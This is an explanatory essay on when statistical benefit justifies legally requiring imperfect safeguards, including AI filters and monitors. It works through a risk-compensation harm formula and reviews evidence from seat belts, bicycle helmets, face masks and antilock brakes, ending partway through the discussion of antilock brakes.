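# When Statistical Benefit Should Justify Mandating Imperfect AI Safeguards

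## The case for requiring safeguards that sometimes fail

A safeguard is a device, filter, monitor or procedure meant to prevent harm or make it less severe. The law requires many safeguards, such as seat belts and airbags in cars. Lawmakers now face similar decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether to require chatbots to respond in a set way when a user mentions suicide, or whether to require companies to monitor AI agents that write and run code.

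No safeguard of this kind works every time. Some have known failures, which are types of case where the safeguard will predictably not work, or will itself do harm. People who feel protected may also take more risks, a response that economists and psychologists call risk compensation. So the case for a mandate, a legal requirement to install or operate a safeguard, usually rests on statistical benefit: total expected harm falls across everyone affected, whoever the individual winners and losers are. The argument goes roughly like this:

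1. The safeguard lowers total harm, even after subtracting the harm it causes.
2. Left to themselves, too few people or companies adopt it.
3. A legal requirement would raise adoption, at a cost worth paying for the harm it prevents.
4. So the law should require the safeguard, although it will sometimes fail.

Most of the debate is about step 1, but step 2 matters as much, because a law adds only paperwork if everyone would buy the safeguard anyway.

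One reason to expect too few people to adopt safeguards voluntarily is that safeguards often protect people other than the buyer. A driver who pays for better brakes also protects pedestrians, but has no selfish reason to consider them. Vaccination also protects others, yet voluntary uptake need not fall short. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination*, modelled self-interested people deciding whether to take a partly effective vaccine. When the disease was contagious enough and the vaccine moderately effective, everyone in the model chose to be vaccinated. Anyone proposing a mandate should therefore have to show that too few people would adopt the safeguard without one.

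Another reason to require safeguards is that buyers can rarely tell a good one from a bad one, and in AI the seller does much of the evaluation. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under the companies' own safety frameworks, the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found, for example, that one developer's framework listed ways of testing whether its safeguards work, which the assessors commended, but offered them only as "potential" tests and did not say what evidence would be enough.

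Competition is another reason to require safeguards. A company that pays for a safeguard while its rivals do not may lose business to them, even if all of them would prefer that everybody paid. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two kinds of firm, the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. In the model, a suitable minimum standard for both acts as a commitment device, and safety and performance are both higher than with no regulation or with rules for only one kind of firm. A weak standard applied to the wrong kind of firm can backfire. These results are theoretical and not based on an observed market, but they explain how a firm might welcome a rule that it would never follow alone. For now, the rules are mostly optional. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies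 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

Opponents object that a mandate forces people to accept a safeguard that will predictably fail or injure some of them, which raises a question of fairness even if the total benefit exceeds the harm. They also warn that people can come to trust the safeguard more than its performance warrants and stop looking for its mistakes. The estimate of benefit may be little better than a guess, they add, especially when the harm is rare. Finally, a different measure might do more good. Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson argued in *Selling AI* (2019) that promoters of self-driving cars used claims about lives saved to steer discussion away from other ways of making roads safer.

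### The harm formula

Some of this dispute is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each use of a product, such as a car trip or a chatbot conversation, carries an expected harm r without the safeguard. The safeguard prevents a share e of that harm. Users respond by taking more risk, in proportion b, and the safeguard adds some new harm n of its own. Expected harm per use becomes

r(1 + b)(1 − e) + n

Suppose there are 100 injuries per million trips and the safeguard prevents half of them, leaving 50. If drivers then take 20% more risk, the 50 become 60. If the device itself also injures five people, the total is 65. The safeguard still reduces injuries, but by 35 instead of 50.

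If n is zero, extra risk-taking cancels the gain when (1 + b)(1 − e) = 1, that is, when b = e/(1 − e).

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Rise in risk-taking that cancels the benefit | Harm left if risk-taking rises 20%, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 108% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 900% | 12% |

The rule is very lopsided. A modest loss of care that hardly matters for a strong safeguard turns a weak one into a net harm. This is why "people will just be less careful" can be a devastating objection to one mandate and a trivial objection to another, and why it needs a number attached. (How much people really do compensate is an empirical matter, and the answer differs by safeguard.)

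If the safeguard also causes new harm, a smaller rise in risk-taking is enough to cancel its benefit. The break-even rise falls further, to (e − n/r)/(1 − e), so a safeguard that prevents half the original harm but causes new harm equal to a tenth of it breaks even at an 80% rise in risk-taking instead of 100%. If n is as large as the harm prevented, the safeguard has no net benefit even if nobody changes their behaviour.

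More use has the same effect as riskier use. If a safeguard that halves the harm per trip leads people to make twice as many trips, just as many people get hurt as before. The two effects multiply: 40% more trips and 43% more risk per trip also cancel a 50% safeguard. Extra use is easier to overlook because deaths per mile can fall while total deaths rise. In the formula, extra use also multiplies n, which extra risk-taking does not. The formula counts only harm, so it leaves out whatever people gain from the extra trips or speed.

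Health researchers have for years calculated how much of a measure's protection remains if the people using it take more risks. Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*, used a randomised trial in which circumcision cut men's risk of infection by 60%, although the circumcised men had 18% more sexual contacts than the control group. They assumed a 25% rise outside the trial, which reduced the net protection to 50%. Risky behaviour would have had to rise by 150% to cancel the benefit, or by 52% if the true protection was 34%, the bottom of the plausible range. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* applies the same calculation to a preventive drug. If the drug is 64% effective and risky behaviour rises by 20%, 43.2% of the original infections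 remain.

The simple break-even calculation fails when the hazard is very common. Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, calculated that where infection is unlikely, a 2.5-fold increase in exposure cancels the benefit of a 60% effective vaccine, and a 20- to 30-fold increase cancels the benefit of a 95% effective one. But the model counts a person as infected only once, so past a certain point extra exposure adds little to the risk. If an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is 5% or more, no amount of extra exposure cancels the benefit of the 95% effective vaccine. Because the result depends so strongly on the background risk, a break-even figure from one setting may not hold in another.

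A single value of b also doesn't show who is compensating. In the model behind *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea*, a circumcision programme averts 11,200 infections. Many men there already have other kinds of foreskin cut, which protect less well. If condom use drops by 10% among all men with cuts, old and new, the programme instead leads to 4,120 additional infections. The damage comes from false confidence among people the programme never treated. Risk compensation can also harm others. Kahn and colleagues conceded in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention* (2007) that they had left out compensation by men who were already infected. Including it would have lowered their estimate.

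The hazard can also adapt. *Risk compensation after HIV-1 vaccination may accelerate viral adaptation and reduce cost-effectiveness* describes a partly effective vaccine that costs $157 per infection averted if neither the virus nor the public changes. Viral resistance or risk compensation alone roughly triples that cost, and together they can raise it 24-fold. Similarly, e is no longer constant for a content filter, software that blocks or alters harmful text or images, when people learn how to get round it.

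### Efficacy and effectiveness

The argument so far depends on where e comes from. Efficacy is how much harm a safeguard prevents in a test, with behaviour held fixed. Effectiveness is how much harm it prevents in real use, after people have adapted. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reduces the medical version of this distinction to two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" The answers differ because trials use motivated participants, trained staff and close supervision, while people in daily practice are tired and have other things to do. Effectiveness is often lower than efficacy, but *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* points out that it can also be higher, since doctors and patients may choose the treatment where it suits them best.

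The e in the formula is efficacy, and this creates an easy mistake. Crash statistics from real roads already include behaviour. If cars with some device have 30% fewer fatal crashes than otherwise similar cars without it, those are crashes by drivers who knew about the device and had every chance to drive faster because of it. Subtracting a further allowance for risk compensation would count the same thing twice. (Such comparisons have their own troubles: careful people may be the ones who buy the device, and a rate per mile misses any growth in miles.)

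A catch rate from a test, by contrast, does not account for changes in behavior. Engineers run a filter over a fixed collection of dangerous and harmless examples and count what it stops. This doesn't show whether users would learn to rephrase requests or parents would relax because the filter is on. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people and found that researchers had evaluated few of the proposed protections, often for technical performance rather than protection from harm. They cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations. If e in the formula is set to two thirds on that basis, risk-taking could rise by up to 200% before the safeguard stopped reducing harm. But catching a risky conversation does not necessarily prevent an injury, and the test does not measure b.

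*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's critique of the car industry to AI and warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. (AUC is a standard score for how well a classifier tells two classes apart.) Evidence is also lacking because companies develop and release models so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The same report recommends using several safeguards in sequence, so that one may work where another fails. Two safeguards that each stop half the harm will together leave a quarter of it if their failures are independent, but half if they miss the same cases.

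### What an average can hide

Even a correct estimate of total harm may not show who is harmed. Imagine a car safety system that cuts deaths among occupants from 1,000 to 700 a year while deaths among cyclists rise from 100 to 200. The total falls by 200, but cyclists, who did not buy the cars, are twice as likely to die. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the example of cyclists to argue that society might reject self-driving cars that improve safety overall but make one group less safe.

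Shifts like this can happen even when a safeguard is well designed. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes that infections can fall across a whole population while some women face more danger than before, because they take a partner's circumcision as a sign that he is HIV-negative. The burden of filters and detectors may fall on the people least able to adapt. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI in scholarly publishing, observes that sophisticated users can work around a control while ordinary users still bear its false positives, the harmless cases it wrongly blocks or flags.

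Rare disasters are harder to account for because the data may not contain any. Suppose a safeguard prevents 100 deaths a year but also creates a 1-in-400 chance each year of an accident that kills 50,000 people. That risk adds an expected 125 deaths a year, so the safeguard does more harm than good. Yet there is about a 98% chance that a ten-year record would show a thousand lives saved and no accident. A monitor that every company relied on could follow this pattern if it had one blind spot.

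Even ordinary road deaths are rare enough to make a driverless car's safety hard to measure by test driving. Americans drive about 100 million miles for each death. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would need 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than that. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015. RAND reported that this was enough to suggest fewer minor crashes, but far too little to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

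### The cost of waiting

Weak data alone is not a good reason for governments to delay requiring safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, is the clearest attempt to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. It compares US road deaths if regulators admitted the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if regulators held out for 75% or 90%. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the findings that the 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every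 combination the researchers tried in the long term, in many cases by more than half a million.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection, so sales start in 2040. The cars are then adopted faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

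The 10% head start explains very little of the gap between the scenarios. A few early adopters driving slightly safer cars would save few lives, and by the formula above, an 11% increase in driving would cancel even that benefit. The gap comes mainly from the assumption that cars on the road learn from experience, so that early release brings near-perfection five years before the strict rule allows a single sale. Kalra and Groves think this is likely, because large improvements may be hard to reach before deployment, but they do not claim to have shown it. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user supplies assumptions about the growth in driving, the speed of adoption, the safety of the cars at launch and later, and whether owners can upgrade old cars, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

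RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report. This seems a smaller worry than the model's assumptions, since anyone can run the model with different ones. Kalra did stress the danger of a public backlash. A crash by even a relatively safe car could stop the industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. The report's advice is therefore milder than its title. It suggests that a requirement somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect" may save the most lives, and acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had met it.

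The argument from the 500 scenarios is also about permitting self-driving cars. Nobody in those scenarios has to buy one, whereas a mandate reaches people who would have refused. The point that delay causes harm also applies to a compulsory safeguard, provided that the safeguard already reduces harm when the law takes effect. The point that technology improves through use applies only partly, because a seat belt does not improve with use and a filter improves only if somebody records its failures and fixes them.

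## Seat belts, helmets and masks: do protected people take more risks?

If people take more risks when they feel protected, whether a safeguard still reduces harm depends on how much more risk they take. Arguments about this usually go back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied safety features that the US government had made compulsory in new cars during the 1960s. According to Econlib, these included seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a tougher windshield, dual brakes and a padded dashboard. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman estimated that they had no benefit. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

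### Peltzman's model and its critics

Peltzman assumed that drivers want to stay alive but also want what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills, some recklessness), which raises their chance of dying. A seat belt makes intensity less dangerous. Someone who used to drive at 60 mph without a belt may be able to drive at 65 with one and still be less likely to die, so a rational driver will probably take part of the gain as speed. The model doesn't determine how large that part is. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, stresses that the driver may well end up safer than before, but by less than the engineers predicted.

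A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so e is zero for them in the harm formula, and any extra risk drivers take leaves pedestrians worse off. If drivers take 10% more risk, pedestrians face 10% more danger. This is why so many researchers look for risk compensation in the deaths of people outside the car.

Peltzman's test used US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He related death rates in the years before regulation to income, alcohol, speed, young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then projected what later death rates would have been without the new rules. The actual rates were no lower than the projected ones. Deaths had also shifted from people in cars towards pedestrians, and there were more crashes that damaged only property, as one would expect if drivers were trading safety for speed.

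The result depends on the projection. If it was too low, the comparison would miss a real saving of lives. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains H. C. Joksch's criticism and Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. He also complained that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths.

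Other economists then reran the analysis with better data and no longer found a full offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added road type, truck traffic and car weight. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model and found little or no offset.

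Peltzman has conceded much of this. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the remaining debate is about the size of the response in particular cases. He also calls it ridiculous to think he was ever against wearing seat belts.

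### Wilde and Adams go further

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. In his theory, each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to keep perceived risk at that level, as a thermostat does with temperature. If a seat belt makes driving feel safer than the target, the driver speeds up until the perceived risk returns to it. So the theory implies that no device or law can lower the accident rate for long unless it changes the target. Wilde's theory predicts a complete offset, whereas Peltzman's model allows an offset of any size, and Peltzman concluded from evidence that it was complete.

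Defenders of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, as nervous drivers took great care, but accident rates were back to their old level within a year. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but weak evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than on the left once everyone is used to it, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old rate.

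More fundamentally, Wilde's theory does not say how to measure the target level of risk. If deaths fall after a new law and stay down, a defender of the theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too.

Wilde advised rewarding people for staying safe. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes incentive plans at two American mines, which researchers followed for 11 and 12 years. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and about 2% at the other, with no sign of the effect wearing off. These reductions are impressive, but we would expect miners to respond to a bonus even if people have no target level of risk.

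John Adams, a British geographer and a leading supporter of Wilde's theory, applied it to seat-belt laws. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, recounts how Adams took his objections as far as the House of Commons. Adams argued that belted drivers would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, and that deaths among these groups would soon cancel out the lives saved in cars. Libertarians usually objected that people who refuse to wear a belt endanger only themselves, whereas Adams claimed that making drivers wear one endangers others.

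A single number, f, is enough to compare these positions. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) defines the actual safety gain as (1 + f) times the gain engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. If people don't react, f is 0. If they cancel the benefit exactly, f is −1, and below −1 the measure reduces safety. In the harm formula's terms, f = −b(1 − e)/e when the safeguard adds no new harm. A belt that prevents 45% of deaths, worn by drivers who take 10% more risk, has an f of about −0.12, so the wearer keeps nearly nine tenths of the benefit. Wilde's theory requires an f close to −1 in the long run.

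The same chapter places some real safety measures on this scale. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but used up only part of the extra grip. Marked crosswalks did much worse. In a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in the marked ones and 31 in the unmarked. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. The markings apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

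### Britain's seat-belt law

Adams's prediction could be tested in Britain after Parliament made seat belts compulsory for people in the front seats of cars and light vans from 31 January 1983. The law was at first a three-year trial, and Parliament insisted on a proper evaluation. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* analysed monthly casualty counts from January 1979, allowing for trends, seasons and traffic, and found clear reductions in casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers.

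Harvey and Durbin, in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986), fitted a statistical model to monthly casualties, using data that Vrolix reports ran from 1969 to 1984. After the seat belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and by 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out risk compensation as the cause of these rises, but other things could have changed at the same time. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* attributed the changes among other road users to normal fluctuation.

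Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle* (1986) offers some support for the cautious view. It quotes a finding that casualties also rose significantly among people in buses, coaches and heavy goods vehicles. Seat belts in cars seem unlikely to have caused that, so something else may have been making the roads more dangerous for several groups.

Adams dealt with part of this problem by comparing pedestrians and cyclists hit by vehicles that the law covered with those hit by vehicles that it didn't. If the roads had become more dangerous in general, both groups should be affected, whereas risk compensation should affect only the first. Adams found that the covered vehicles' share of fatal crashes had risen. Later researchers adjusted for how far each kind of vehicle had travelled, which removed part of the effect. In a 1997 reanalysis, Dulisse argued that the earlier studies had understated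 the effect by including irrelevant data, and estimated that the number of injured pedestrians and cyclists had risen by 7% to 13%.

So making drivers safer may well have done some harm to British pedestrians and cyclists. Adams had predicted that this harm would cancel the benefit to drivers, but Pfafferott reports that the studies Parliament had insisted on did not support that prediction.

### Seat-belt laws in the United States

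American states adopted belt laws one by one, starting with New York in December 1984, which allows a better test than a single national law. An early study by Evans and Graham, covering all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, found about 8% fewer deaths among people in cars. It also found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths in states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. These figures are close to the British ones, and for a while they looked like good evidence of partial compensation.

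In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav suspected that some of the apparent offset in this literature arose because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Places with more deaths would then have more belted drivers, and belts would appear to cause the deaths. Cohen and Einav showed the problem in data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. In a simple regression, higher belt use went with more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as Peltzman's theory predicts. But it also went with more deaths among people in cars, which belts are unlikely to have caused, since they prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash.

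To avoid this problem, they first compared each state with itself over time, which removed permanent differences between states. They then considered only the changes in belt use that came from the laws, whose timing seemed to depend more on legislative politics than on the number of deaths. A law that let police stop drivers for being unbelted alone (primary enforcement) raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and a weaker law (secondary enforcement) raised it by about 11. Each extra point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. The effect on people outside cars was no longer distinguishable from zero.

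However, the published standard error around this estimate of zero is large enough that raising belt use from 68% to 90% could have increased deaths outside cars by 5% or 6%. With about 5,000 such deaths a year, that would be fewer than 300 extra deaths, compared with the 1,500 to 3,000 lives that Cohen and Einav expected the increase to save. Their data therefore allow for some compensation, but not for anything close to a full offset. In one version of the analysis, primary enforcement itself was associated with roughly 8% more deaths outside cars. The result disappears in another version, and Cohen and Einav say that they cannot explain it.

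Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. In most versions of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars did not change. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from secondary to primary enforcement was usually associated with more of these deaths. The benefit of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method.

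The government had predicted that reaching 90% belt use would save 5,536 lives a year, far more than Cohen and Einav found. A prediction can be too high for reasons other than reckless driving. Cohen and Einav think the government relied on a poor measure of belt use, taken from drivers in fatal crashes. A shortfall in lives saved is not evidence of compensation unless someone also shows that behaviour changed.

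A few researchers have watched for that change directly. In a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller in 1988, people who first drove without a belt and then put one on sped up. A Dutch follow-up used a real car on real roads and recruited people who normally refused to wear a belt. Once buckled up, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later, according to an article in ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, by one of the go-kart researchers. On the other hand, Science Serving Society cites field studies in which drivers compelled to wear belts behaved much as one would expect them to without belts, and puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. (It would be above zero if fastening a belt reminded people that they might crash.)

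The Dutch result matters for mandates even if the average effect is tiny. A seat belt law mainly affects people who would otherwise refuse to wear one. They may also be the people whose risk-taking increases most when they are belted, and a study of volunteers can miss this.

### Bicycle helmets

The evidence that helmets protect cyclists in a crash is strong. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reviews the main meta-analyses. One, which pooled 40 studies, found that helmets lowered the odds of serious head injury by 69% and of fatal head injury by 65%, but had no clear effect on neck injuries. Another, which pooled 55 studies, found reductions of 60% for serious head injury and 71% for fatal head injury.

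These numbers are very weak evidence about risk compensation, because most of the underlying studies compare helmeted and bareheaded cyclists who have already crashed. If helmets made people ride more recklessly and crash twice as often, the odds of injury in each crash would look just as good. The figures therefore come closer to measuring efficacy than effectiveness.

Studies of helmet laws address the question more directly, because their injury totals would include injuries from any extra crashes. A meta-analysis of 21 studies found fewer head injuries after the laws, especially serious ones, and a larger benefit when the law applied to adults as well as children. One study found 46% fewer cyclist deaths after Australia's law. But total deaths can also fall because fewer people cycle, so these results don't establish how carefully the remaining cyclists ride.

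Büth and colleagues rely on an earlier review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, which found little to no support for the idea that helmets increase risk-taking, and some signs that helmeted cyclists are more careful. Results from individual studies are mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't, and a third in which people who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often. The third result could mean that people who ride in dangerous places wear helmets because of the danger.

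*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Nobody was cycling, and the experimenters told participants that the helmet was only there to hold the device. The people in helmets still scored higher on tests of risk-taking. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. Whatever the explanation, this can't be the trade-off Peltzman described, because the helmet made nothing in the experiment safer. The result is also far from showing that helmets cause crashes.

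### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that face masks would likewise give a false sense of security, so that wearers and those around them would stop keeping their distance or washing their hands. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers on the question in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* and found no consistent evidence either way.

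Results on masks differed by method. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or stood further away. One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. People kept that normal distance from a masked person and stood further from an unmasked one, so the difference in that study came from extra caution around unmasked people rather than carelessness around masked ones.

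*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test on the streets of Paris. An experimenter, masked or unmasked, stood one metre from a pedestrian and asked for directions while a colleague recorded how close the pedestrian came. In more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people stood 12% to 18% closer to a masked character.

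They also tested Wilde's proposed mechanism. Pedestrians were more likely to think the risk of infection was low when the experimenter wore a mask, and those who felt safer for that reason stood 4 to 15 centimetres closer. In the laboratory, people whose sense of risk didn't change showed no clear change in distance. So perceived safety does seem to drive the behaviour, as Wilde thought. But it did not drive people back to their original level of risk. Aranguren and colleagues fed their results into a model of contagion, making assumptions as unfavourable to masks as they thought credible: the mask halves the risk, and the person comes 15 centimetres closer because of it. Masks still reduced the risk of infection. (The calculation covers a short conversation. It would miss people who felt safe enough to go to a party.)

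### Predicting when people will compensate

If crosswalk paint can backfire while seat belts keep most of their benefit, it would be useful to know in advance which safeguards people are likely to offset by taking more risks. James Hedlund reviewed the evidence in a lecture published in 2000 and proposed four factors for predicting this, which Vrolix summarises.

The first is visibility, because people don't react to a measure they haven't noticed. Few drivers know whether their car has reinforcing beams inside the doors, so the beams are unlikely to make them reckless. Drivers on studded tyres, however, can feel the grip when they corner.

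The next factor is how the measure affects the person, which can be physically or mentally. Better brakes make a car easier to handle, and a mask can make a stranger seem less infectious. If a safeguard changes neither the task nor the sense of danger, people have no reason to adjust their behavior, as with the laboratory participants who thought the mask made no difference.

People also need a reason to take more risk, because carelessness is rarely enjoyable in itself. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction to cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave them a car that accelerated faster, which added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They wanted to get across, and the faster car let them go sooner. Someone with nothing to gain by using the extra margin would probably have kept it.

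Hedlund's last factor is control, meaning how free people are to change their behavior. Ordinary drivers have a lot of freedom, since police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A truck driver whose vehicle has a speed limiter has much less, and cannot respond to a stronger cab by driving faster than the limiter allows.

These factors help explain why belts have done better than Peltzman feared. A belt is easy to notice, but it does nothing for the driver until there is a crash, so drivers don't learn from ordinary driving how much more risk they could get away with. Devices that prevent crashes give drivers that feedback all the time, which may be why Munich taxi drivers drove faster once they had antilock brakes.

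Hedlund's list has no weights, however, so it cannot give a value for b. The studies of belts, helmets and masks cannot give one for a different safeguard either. They are reason to expect some compensation in some places, and to doubt anyone who assumes it will be complete, but its size has to be measured for each safeguard. For a mandate, the measurement should include the people who would have refused the safeguard and anyone they might hurt.

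## Antilock brakes: the requirement US regulators put off

Antilock brakes (ABS) performed very well in tests, but cars that had them were in about as many fatal crashes as cars that didn't. In the 1990s, US regulators considered requiring ABS in every new car but put off the decision after seeing the crash data. Some researchers blamed risk compensation. Others have tested that explanation in several ways, including an experiment that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS.

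### How antilock brakes work

Few drivers brake well in an emergency. Some press the pedal too gently, and others press so hard that the wheels lock and slide. The car keeps going straight ahead however the driver steers if the front wheels lock, and it can spin if the rear wheels do. When ABS detects that a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver only has to keep pressing hard.

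Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe tests that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. Expert drivers made emergency stops in 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel, with the system switched on and then off. No vehicle yawed (turned out of line) in 494 straight-line stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles yawed in 72 of 88 stops on a very slippery wet sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. When the road was slicker under one side of the vehicle than the other, a panic stop without ABS often spun the vehicle completely around. Drivers with ABS could also follow a curve or change lanes during a panic stop on a wet surface.

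The effect on stopping distance was less consistent. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete, 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and 43% on the wet sealant, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel. Locked wheels push up a heap of gravel that helps slow the car, and ABS prevents this by keeping the wheels turning. Loose snow has a similar effect. ABS therefore had a known failure from the start, and a later round of NHTSA tests found almost the same figure for gravel.

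These tests measured efficacy. The drivers knew they had to brake hard and steer gently, which is difficult for ordinary people in a panic, and none of the tests began with a car that was already sliding. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a German engineer who predicted that ABS in every car would cut serious accidents by 10% to 15%. Such forecasts assumed that people with better brakes would keep the same speeds and following distances as before.

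### The 1996 decision

In 1991 Congress instructed NHTSA to consider whether cars needed further brake standards, including one for ABS. The agency asked for evidence and opinions in a January 1994 notice and received more than 140 replies. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Antilock Brake Systems for Light Vehicles* (1996) summarises them. About 35% of the private citizens who replied wanted a requirement, and the rest wanted to leave the choice to buyers. Toyota and two brake manufacturers supported a requirement. Ford, Chrysler, Honda and several other carmakers opposed it, as did the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Twenty-four people described bad experiences with ABS, mostly on slippery roads, where they had apparently assumed that it would stop the car sooner.

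By then the first crash statistics were arriving. In January 1994 a study of insurance claims compared 1992 cars with standard ABS to the 1991 versions of the same models without it, and found no difference in the number or size of claims. NHTSA's own analysis of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 followed in December. Cars with ABS were in 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians. But they were in 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road and rolled over or hit something fixed, such as a tree. Overall, the effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. In 1996 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the same 28% increase in more recent data.

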